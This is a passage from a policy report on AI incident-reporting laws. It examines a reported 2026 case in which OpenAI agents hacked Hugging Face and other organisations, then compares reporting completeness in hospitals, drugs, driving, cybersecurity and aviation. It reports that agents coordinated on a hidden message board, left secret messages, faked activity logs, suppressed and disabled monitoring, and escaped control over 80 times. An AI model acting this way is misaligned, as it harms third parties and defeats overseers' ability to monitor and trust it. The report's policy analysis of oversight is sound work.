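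The state read the law more narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the agency that receives the reports, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow testified before some of the relevant evidence was public. Later in August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, in which METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding bears directly on deception, the element for which Arnold and Llerena had lacked evidence a month earlier. It does not settle whether there was a catastrophic risk, so the state's conclusion may still be right, but the case for reporting became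 stronger after the state answered.

Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the purpose of reporting backwards. A regulator often needs an investigation to learn whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, yet SB 53 requires a report only if those things are true. They would base the duty on how much the government could learn from an event. Developers would have to report loss of control, model theft, unexpected behaviour in dangerous fields and serious security failures, even if no harm resulted.

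If California's 15-day reporting period had started with discovery on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement, so the company acted quickly enough to meet the deadline. If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A report filed then could have drawn attention to the testing before the worst of the attack, but OpenAI's staff took the alert for normal test activity, so they probably would not have filed one.

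Even a timely report might have contained little, because the law requires only a short statement. OpenAI's voluntary announcement included more, but Arnold and Llerena list more than a dozen questions it left unanswered, including how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, how quickly it warned the victim and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local while running for Congress that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. Because it never took effect, nobody can test how regulators would have applied it.

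### Other duties, and the European AI Office

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July. An earlier start date would not have changed the result, because they use the same four categories. The EU's duty for general-purpose models already applied.

The European definition has no deception test, but it covers only incidents that led to one of its listed harms. The closest in this case would be serious harm to property. California says the attack tied up Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, and it is doubtful whether that qualifies. The same question arises more directly with the German website, because the harm happened inside the EU. Mission Local's account of that incident does not establish how much damage the agents did.

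It is not publicly known whether OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office. The company statements reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (KQED, KPBS and the Associated Press, 2026) do not mention the Office. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, discuss it only as a body that will soon receive useful information. The Office could have received a confidential report without announcing it, so the lack of any public mention is weak evidence either way.

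More general laws may have imposed duties on the hacked organisations. KQED notes that California requires a hacked company to disclose a breach of personal data, but no equivalent rule required the company whose model did the hacking to tell the public. If agents took personal data from 20 organisations, each might have to work out its own obligations, while the developer, which knew the most about what happened, had none under SB 53.

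### What OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine

The METR and Redwood investigation is the best independent evidence of what the agents did. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigation is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI disclosed the incident properly, because of the conditions the investigators worked under.

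OpenAI chose to give the investigators access, and their review covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover the irregular activity in May. It also ended a week before the date OpenAI says it identified its own agents, so the investigators did not review the days when the company found out, contacted others and decided what to announce. Mission Local reports that, at OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the problem.

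The date on which OpenAI knew, the most important one for judging its candour, therefore still rests on the company's word. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question.

### What a subpoena added

State attorneys general tried to fill the gap with powers that don't come from AI reporting laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) announced a joint letter from 15 states asking OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely. Such a letter is not binding. Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which it announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

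California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter that the state says mostly covered already public information. According to the state, the company supplied blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, but not the documents the state had demanded.

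In the inquiry, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No reporting duty had produced this figure. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Infobae, which cites NBC News. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28.

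On either count, the public had heard about at most roughly a third of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI noticed (27 ÷ 80 = 34%, and 28 ÷ 80 = 35%). This is rare evidence of the share submitted, the last of the four filters that determine completeness, although the recipient here was the public and not a shared body. The share of all such incidents that the public heard about can't be higher, because the 80 exclude any that OpenAI missed. If, hypothetically, OpenAI noticed only half of them, the public heard about at most about 17%.

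IBTimes UK stresses that the company reported these 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may never have reached an outside system, and a company might reasonably decide not to announce a minor escape that it caught at once. According to Inc. Russia, the lawsuit describes dozens of organisations that OpenAI had informed about intrusions, even though the public had not heard about most of them. These include cases in which agents reached employees' personal data.

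SB 53 might have required reports of many of these incidents if its third category did not require an injury. The number of required reports would still depend on whether regulators interpreted "loss of control" as broadly as OpenAI did in its answer to the state.

At least one disclosure may fall under the law as it stands. In early October, according to a complaint cited by the Associated Press, OpenAI announced that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. This resembles the deception described in the fourth category, and it did not happen in a safety test. A reporting duty would again depend on whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have filed a report without the public knowing, because such reports are confidential.

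California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities for each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000, but it might count violations quite differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

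The attorney general is acting here as a slow backstop. The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and the state still lacked the full list of incidents. Officials also need a reason to use a general power to investigate. Without the disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI in July, California might not have known what to ask about.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

In a post on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post.

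This was a change of position for OpenAI. The Next Web reports that the company had fought SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI's post, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

The passage that Engadget quotes calls for a duty to monitor, which is different from a duty to report. Monitoring would increase the share of incidents that developers notice, but without a new reporting threshold, they could still have no obligation to tell anyone about the additional incidents.

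OpenAI's definition is also narrow, since it requires both bypassed security and a threat to confidential information. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and the alleged access to non-public Australian data, but not an agent taking over a website without threatening confidential information. SAFE's draft requires only unauthorised entry, so it would count the takeover.

Some critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra monitoring would burden smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot afford compliance costs. Kimura also said the protections might be necessary, and the proposal could still be good even if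 OpenAI made it out of self-interest. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's specific request because many policymakers do not yet realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI made the proposal in the last days of California's legislative session. Newsom's recommendations of November go further on reporting.

### Two interpretations of the record

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can fairly say that it worked where the law did not. SB 53 covered neither the Hugging Face breach nor the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, yet all three developers told the public. OpenAI named itself a day after its reported discovery, then published a technical report, let in outside investigators and began contacting affected organisations. It could have done much less and still met its legal duties. After the lawsuit, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri described this work to the Associated Press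 as "extensive and transparent".

Voluntary reporting also had a downside for OpenAI. KPBS notes that California drew on the company's own disclosures in its complaint. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. That gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

But the disclosures were also late and selective. OpenAI spoke about Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face itself had gone public, and Hugging Face would have gone on looking for the attacker. Journalists made the German incident public. Most of the losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California had never been public, and the company limited what its invited investigators could examine. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures are better evidence of voluntary candour, because no victim is known to have forced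 them. Even so, both companies spoke within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, when reporters and officials were already asking how often such incidents happened.

The record does not allow a fair comparison between voluntary reporting and a legal duty. In the state's view, California's duty did not apply to these events, so they show the effect of a narrow threshold but cannot show whether developers would have obeyed a duty that did apply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all, a separate problem that a wider definition would not solve.

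The number of undisclosed incidents is unknown. KQED points out that other developers may have had escapes without reporting them. Pusateri may have meant that every major laboratory has had incidents of its own, in which case the public has not heard about all of them, or only that they all recognise the risk.

Investigators could estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two independent lists, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a developer's internal list has 80 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer's list then contains half of the incidents the researchers found. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is about 160 (80 × 20 ÷ 10). The true total would probably be higher, because large, easily noticed incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. California cannot yet make this calculation for OpenAI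 because, according to the state's complaint, the company has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

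## Do legal duties bring in more complete reports in other industries?

American hospitals offer the most direct comparison. In a sample of harmful events that hospitals knew about, the hospitals reported a third of those they were required to report and fewer than a tenth of the rest. A legal duty therefore seems to bring in more reports, but most events still go unreported, either because the law doesn't cover them or because staff don't recognise them as reportable. Evidence from medicines, automated driving and cybersecurity is less direct, but it helps show where reports get lost.

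### Estimating what nobody reported

One way to estimate how many events went unreported is to review records kept for another purpose, such as patients' medical charts. Trained reviewers identify harmful events in a sample of these records, then check which ones were reported. The reviewers miss events that left no trace in the records. If those events also went unreported, reporting is less complete than estimated.

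The other way is to compare two independent lists, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI's incidents. If a regulator's list has n₁ events, a second list has n₂, and m events appear on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

If the regulator's list has 60 events, a second list has 50, and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is about 150 events (60 × 50 ÷ 20). The regulator therefore knows of roughly 40% of all events. The two lists together contain 90 different events, so about 60 appear on neither.

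With lists this short, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 110 to 185, and mistakes in matching can cause larger errors. If analysts recognise only ten of the 20 shared events because the lists describe them differently, the estimate doubles to 300. Using lists that aren't independent makes the estimate too low. If journalists compiled the second list partly from the regulator's announcements, the overlap might rise to 30, and the estimate would fall to 100.

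### Hospitals in 2008

The strongest record reviews come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's watchdog. Physicians reviewed the records of a nationally representative sample of 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. An estimated 13.5% of patients suffered serious harm from their medical care, and another 13.5% suffered temporary harm that needed treatment.

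HHS OIG then asked the hospitals what their own staff had reported. All 189 had an internal incident reporting system, but HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that these systems captured only 14% of the events. Severity made little difference, as staff reported two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, according to HealthExec's *OIG*.

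Medicare legally requires every participating hospital to track harm, so these hospitals already had that duty, but the regulations don't define which events count. Administrators told HHS OIG that staff had not considered roughly three in five of all the events reportable. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time.

Some states also required hospitals to report certain events to the state. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) traced the same events through these state systems, which makes it possible to see how many dropped out at each stage.

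| Stage | Events remaining |
|---|---|
| All harmful events | 100% |
| Occurred in a state with a reporting system | 60% |
| Met that state's reporting threshold | 12% |
| Reported to the state | 1% |

The reporting threshold excluded the largest share of events. About 49% of all events occurred in a state that had a reporting system but did not require reports of that kind of event, so hospitals broke no rule by leaving them out. The 12% that met a threshold came to 35 events in the sample, and hospitals reported three of them.

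For 31 of the other 32 events, the hospital had no record that its staff had recognised the event. In the remaining case, of excessive bleeding in Maryland, the hospital had recorded the event internally but had not told the state. HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify events, not neglecting to report events they knew about. A fine for concealment would have had little direct effect on those 31 cases, although it might have led hospitals to look harder for events.

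Staff can see that a patient is ill and still fail to identify an event. Six of the 32 unreported events contributed to a death, and others needed life-sustaining treatment, so staff were clearly aware of a problem. But they saw a bleed or a coma as part of the patient's illness, not as harm from care. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement in June 2026, when they took an alert about their agents for normal test activity.

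Pennsylvania's broad reporting threshold brought in some reports, but most reportable events there still went unreported. The state required hospitals to report every harmful event, however mild, and accounted for 21 of the 35 reportable events. Its hospitals reported three of the 21 (14%), while hospitals in the other eight states on the list reported none of their 14. The three reports concerned an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure ulcer, all of which caused temporary harm and are common targets of hospital safety campaigns.

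The completeness product from earlier can show how threshold and detection interact here. Hospitals had noticed four of the 35 reportable events (11%) and reported three of those four (75%), so:

60% in a state with a system × 20% above the threshold × 11% noticed × 75% submitted ≈ 1%

| Change, with the other rates held constant | Completeness |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Every state with a system adopts Pennsylvania's threshold | 5% |
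| Hospitals notice every reportable event | 9% |
| Both | 45% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the 75% comes from four events and a broader duty might change how hard staff look for incidents. But they show why a law that requires more kinds of incident to be reported can bring in fewer reports than hoped if nobody improves monitoring, and why better monitoring adds little if most of what it finds isn't reportable.

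### The same hospitals' duty, with detection held constant

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. It identified 299 harmful events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The hospitals had definitely captured 94 of these, or 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% were absent from the hospitals' systems and another 16% were unclear. The title of HHS OIG's report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, refers only to the 49%.

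That is well above the 14% of ten years earlier. HHS OIG takes it as a sign of improvement, but part of the gain may come from a wider measure. The earlier figure counted reports by staff, while the later one also counted events that hospitals found through other surveillance, such as reviews of medical records and real-time patient monitoring. Narrow ideas of harm were still a problem, as staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

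The 94 captured events are a better test of a legal duty than the 2012 study, because the hospitals knew about all of them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* compares events that hospitals had to report with ones they could choose to report. CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare.

| Captured events | Number | Reported outside the hospital |
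|---|---|---|
| Report required | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| – by CMS | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| – by a state | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| Report not required | 79 | 7 (9%) |

Two events fell under both CMS and state rules, so the two subgroups add up to 17.

If a duty made no difference and the events were independent of one another, a gap at least as large as 33% to 9% in the duty's favour would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that duties increase reporting, but the two groups of events differed in other ways. States often limit their rules to the most serious harm, and CMS's rules cover infections that hospitals already report through an established national system, so staff might have reported more of these events even without a duty. The voluntary figure is also too low because it leaves out federally protected reports to patient safety organisations.

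Hospitals that don't routinely report certain infections to CMS face a 1% cut in their Medicare payments, and they can lose more under a second programme. These penalties could explain why compliance was better with CMS's rules than with the states', but the detailed national definitions that come with CMS's rules could explain it just as well. One or two more reports would also have changed either compliance rate a great deal.

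Hospitals still had trouble applying the definitions of reportable events. One hospital didn't report an infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, because staff believed the patient had it on arrival. HHS OIG's reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event. The state-reportable events that went unreported included two that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm, so uncertainty about the rules affected serious cases too.

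HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. Both agencies concerned accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG's tracker still lists it as unimplemented. HHS OIG also recommended that CMS make inspectors give priority to how hospitals track and prevent harm. The tracker shows that this recommendation closed in November 2025 without CMS having carried it out. Without inspection, a hospital that defines harm narrowly has little reason to change its definition.

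### Doctors, drug makers and side effects

Medicines regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports from doctors, nurses and patients who suspect that a drug caused harm. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) gathered 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had found reactions through intensive data collection and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, which means about one reaction in 17 was reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

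In five general-practice studies, median under-reporting was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for reactions of all kinds. In five hospital-based studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. Across nineteen studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%. The review is strong evidence that spontaneous reporting misses most reactions, but its medians pool many kinds of study and don't compare countries that require doctors to report with countries that don't.

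Comparing Nordic countries might help. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues, 2022) notes that Finland, unlike its neighbours, leaves reporting completely voluntary. However, the study surveyed health professionals about their reporting, and their opinions can't establish how many reactions occurred.

Canada comes closer to a before-and-after test. In December 2019 it began requiring hospitals to report serious drug reactions, under Vanessa's Law. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* shows hospitals' share of all reaction reports rising from 1.3% to 9% in 2020, then falling to 6.5% in 2022.

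The jump is large enough that the law probably caused at least part of it. But the hospitals' share of reports doesn't measure how complete their reporting is. If drug companies or patients send in more reports, that share falls even if hospitals behave as before, and the pandemic began just as the duty did. Researchers who reviewed the records of 500 patients at one heart and lung hospital in Quebec found 302 serious reactions between 2018 and 2021, and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them to the regulator, before or after the law. One hospital can't represent the whole country, but its records can be used to count serious reactions whether or not anyone reported them, which the national figures can't.

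Hospitals under the same law also reported at very different rates. Between 2020 and 2022, five hospitals in one Quebec City group sent 1,713 reports, seven in Hamilton sent 313, and four in Toronto sent 38. The Quebec City group sent about 36 times as many per hospital as the Toronto group. The legal duty was the same for all of them, so it can't explain the difference, though size and patient mix may explain some of it. The Canadian evaluators concluded that hospitals needed more education and outreach before mandatory reporting could reach its full potential.

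The United States has both compulsory and voluntary channels for reporting adverse drug reactions. Doctors and patients may report a reaction directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or tell the manufacturer, which must report any serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 days of learning of it. *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports* (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, 2016) compared the quality of reports from the two channels. It counted a report as reasonably complete if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. According to Pharmafile's *Pharma adverse event FDA reports are inadequate*, 49.4% of manufacturers' serious reports met that standard, compared with 85% of direct reports.

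Despite its title, the study measures reliability in the sense used here, because it looks at how fully people filled in the form, not how many reactions they reported. Doctors who write to the FDA have usually seen the patient and chosen to report, while manufacturers often have to write up cases they heard about second-hand, so the difference doesn't show that compulsion makes people careless. Still, some companies did much worse than others. Drug Topics' *Incomplete AERs compromise drug safety monitoring* reports that 15% or fewer of the reports from four companies were reasonably complete, and that no manufacturer matched the 85% for direct reports.

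The compulsory channel makes up for its lower completeness in volume, because manufacturers send about 97% of all reports. If the same split holds for serious cases, 100 reports would include about 48 reasonably complete ones from manufacturers (97 × 0.494) and fewer than three from the direct channel (3 × 0.85). A regulator that gave up compulsory reports because of their poor quality would therefore lose most of its reasonably complete reports.

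Drug manufacturers also miss reporting deadlines. University of Minnesota researchers found that nearly 10% of the reports due within 15 days that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014 were late, according to AJMC, a health care news outlet. One of the researchers, Karaca-Mandic, suggested urging doctors and patients to report directly to the FDA, though direct reports made up only 5% of the total in that period (quoted in Psychiatric News, *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events*).

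A manufacturer's deadline to report a reaction starts only when someone tells the manufacturer about it. The doctors and patients who see reactions first have no such duty, so most reactions would go unreported even if every manufacturer complied perfectly. AI developers are in much the same position when a failure appears only in a product that another company built on their model.

### Automated driving and the Cruise report

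Crashes are harder to overlook than side effects. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It covers vehicles that drive themselves and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before it. A company that fails to report faces daily fines.

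At first, companies had one day to report the more serious crashes. NHTSA's June 2025 amendment gave them five. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes only because a vehicle was towed, and it set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of self-driving vehicles. Counts from before and after the amendment are therefore not directly comparable, because the number of reports could fall even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

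The order applies the same duty to companies that differ greatly in how they detect crashes. When NHTSA first published the data, in June 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes, or 70%. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, whereas some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer to complain. A manufacturer that detected fewer of its cars' crashes would therefore have looked safer. Because of this difference in detection, NHTSA warned against using the totals to rank companies.

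Collecting data automatically doesn't guarantee that reports arrive on time either. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes they described. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The Cruise case shows that a company can file a compulsory report and still withhold the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

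Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, though lawyers it hired to investigate later found that many employees already knew about it at the time. Engineers and regulators most needed to learn about the dragging, because it happened when the automated system moved the car again after a first impact that another driver had largely caused.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its reports. Two months later it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

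A measure of completeness would count the crash as reported, but the report was unreliable because it left out the dragging. The omission came to light because the car's cameras had recorded the dragging and regulators eventually saw the full video. The penalties gave the reporting duty some force, though only after the fact. A similar omission in an AI incident report could easily go undetected in California, where the agency that receives the report cannot inspect the developer's records.

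One case can't show how often companies leave out material facts. To find out, investigators would need to compare a random sample of reports with data from the vehicles, the kind of record review HHS OIG did for hospitals.

### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Companies that suffer a cyberattack have reasons to keep quiet, and for years American officials told Congress that they heard about only a fraction of attacks. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies in fields such as energy, water and health care to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

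The duty binds no one until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 that would cover an estimated 316,000 organisations. It then missed the law's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. The law's first four years therefore provide no evidence on whether companies will comply, though they show how long a binding duty can take to start.

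CIRCIA's penalties are mild compared with NHTSA's. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can go to court. A company doesn't face a fine just for missing the 72-hour reporting deadline. In the reporting model described earlier, these powers add little to the expected penalty for not reporting unless CISA has another way to learn of attacks.

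The best measurement of under-reporting came from an investigation of Hive, a gang that locked victims' data and demanded payment. In July 2022 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) secretly gained access to Hive's network, and for seven months agents could see whom the gang was attacking. When the FBI shut the network down in January 2023, its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

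This record review draws on unusually good records, because the gang had a strong reason to keep track of its victims. A company that receives a ransom demand knows that something has happened, so the missing 80% must have come mostly from decisions not to tell the police. In the hospitals of 2008, by contrast, nearly all the missing reports came from events that staff had not recognised. A legal duty with a credible penalty can increase reporting more when people know about an incident and choose not to report it than when they don't recognise it.

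But Hive's victims were spread over more than 80 countries, and many would fall outside CIRCIA. Some may have told a regulator or an insurer instead of the police. If investigators get into another gang's network after the duty takes effect, they could check how many of the American companies covered by CIRCIA reported in time, and compare them with the gang's victims that had no duty to report.

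## Do confidentiality and immunity bring in more candid reports?

Most of Hive's victims knew criminals had attacked them but didn't tell the police. Lawmakers can respond by punishing victims who don't report or by making it safer to report. American aviation officials have experimented with safer reporting since 1968, and Denmark combined it with a legal duty to report in 2001. Reporting rose sharply in both countries, but other things changed at the same time.

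### Why pilots distrusted the regulator's own scheme

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing at the same place. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that the airline had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

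The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened a reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to discipline pilots and controllers who reported promptly, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA chronology reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007) records that the Air Line Pilots Association was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports.

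Pilots had reasons to doubt the FAA. From 1968 it gave immunity to people who reported near collisions, but many of them came to believe that it had manipulated or omitted their data, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). Relying on testimony to Congress, Eisenbraun says the FAA withdrew the immunity about a year after granting it and reports fell dramatically. However, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) dates the end of the policy to 31 December 1971, four years after it began, so the testimony may also be unreliable about the fall in reports.

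In April 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which does research on aviation but cannot punish pilots. The number of reports rose about tenfold, according to the same hearings. Immunity alone can't explain the rise, since the FAA's scheme had already offered it. The move to NASA may not fully explain it either, because pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, after the FAA removed airline names and aircraft models from the database.

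### From a pilot's report to an alert

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) still works in much the same way. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Eisenbraun's account of the early years describe these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker chooses to send NASA a report, online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and look for urgent hazards. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the Justice Department or the accident investigators with the reporter's name attached.
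3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to fill in gaps. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. It then removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database, and it alerts whoever can correct a hazard.

NASA knows the reporter's name for a short time, so its analysts can ask the reporter questions, which they could not do in a fully anonymous scheme. This makes the reports more reliable.

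NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert from its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In one early case, a controller near Las Vegas directed a pilot to fly at 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The report of this was the second of its kind NASA had received, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA told it about the problem. By December 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

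ASRS gives reporters two separate protections. The first limits what the FAA can learn and use. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and it may not use the report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The second applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it. The FAA then waives any fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

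- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The reporter can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still investigate and formally find a violation, which would cost the reporter this second protection for the next five years.

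### Denmark's duty to report without punishment

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers often did not report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. The chairman of their association described the problem on national television in 2000, and parliament then changed the law.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes a new system in which staff must report safety occurrences, the authorities may not disclose the reports, and nobody can prosecute a person on the basis of their own report. The immunity applies to reports filed within 72 hours and excludes accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse.

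Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, published figures from before and after the change. GAIN Working Group E, made up of aviation safety specialists, includes them in its guide to reporting.

| Reports by Danish air traffic controllers | Year before | First year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 980 | About 65 times |
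| Losses of separation | 15 | 40–50 | About three times |

The second row better measures the change in willingness to report, because it compares the same kind of event. Before the law, controllers had apparently reported only losses of separation, so most of the 65-fold increase came from kinds of events they had not reported before. The regulator had issued lists of what each profession should report, including failed equipment and departures from procedure. In effect, the law lowered the threshold for reporting as well as the risk of reporting.

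The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them (roughly 870) on air traffic control, which is consistent with Nørbjerg's figures. Pilots had already been filing flight reports without protection, and their reports rose by more than 75%, far less than the controllers' did.

These counts can't prove that the share of events reported tripled, because nobody knows how many losses of separation occurred in either year. Air traffic in Europe fell after the attacks of September 2001, so heavier traffic is unlikely to explain the increase in reports. Investigators could measure the share reported by searching old radar recordings for every loss of separation and checking which ones controllers had reported.

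A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of immunity from the rest of the reform. Naviair wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic forms and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who told the people who filed reports what they had found. In the earlier model of a company's decision to report, the law would have changed three quantities at once. Staff could be fined for not reporting, immunity made reporting less risky, and discovery became more likely because pilots and controllers had to report each other's mistakes as well as their own. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller kept immunity only by reporting the same event.

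Denmark's reports go to the aviation regulator, the kind of recipient that American pilots had refused to trust. Denmark's promise of confidentiality was probably more credible because officials who break it commit an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that Naviair keeps reports in a locked compartment that only its safety investigators can open. Investigators give a reporter's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. Managers may then retrain a controller or remove them from duty, but not as a punishment.

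Elsewhere in Europe, reporting remained poor. A study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that safety management had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing, according to FlightGlobal. Erik Merckx, a deputy director, blamed the lack of legal protection for reporters in most European states. His explanation fits the Danish experience, but it is an official's view and not a measured comparison between countries.

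### Pooling data and agreeing on safety measures

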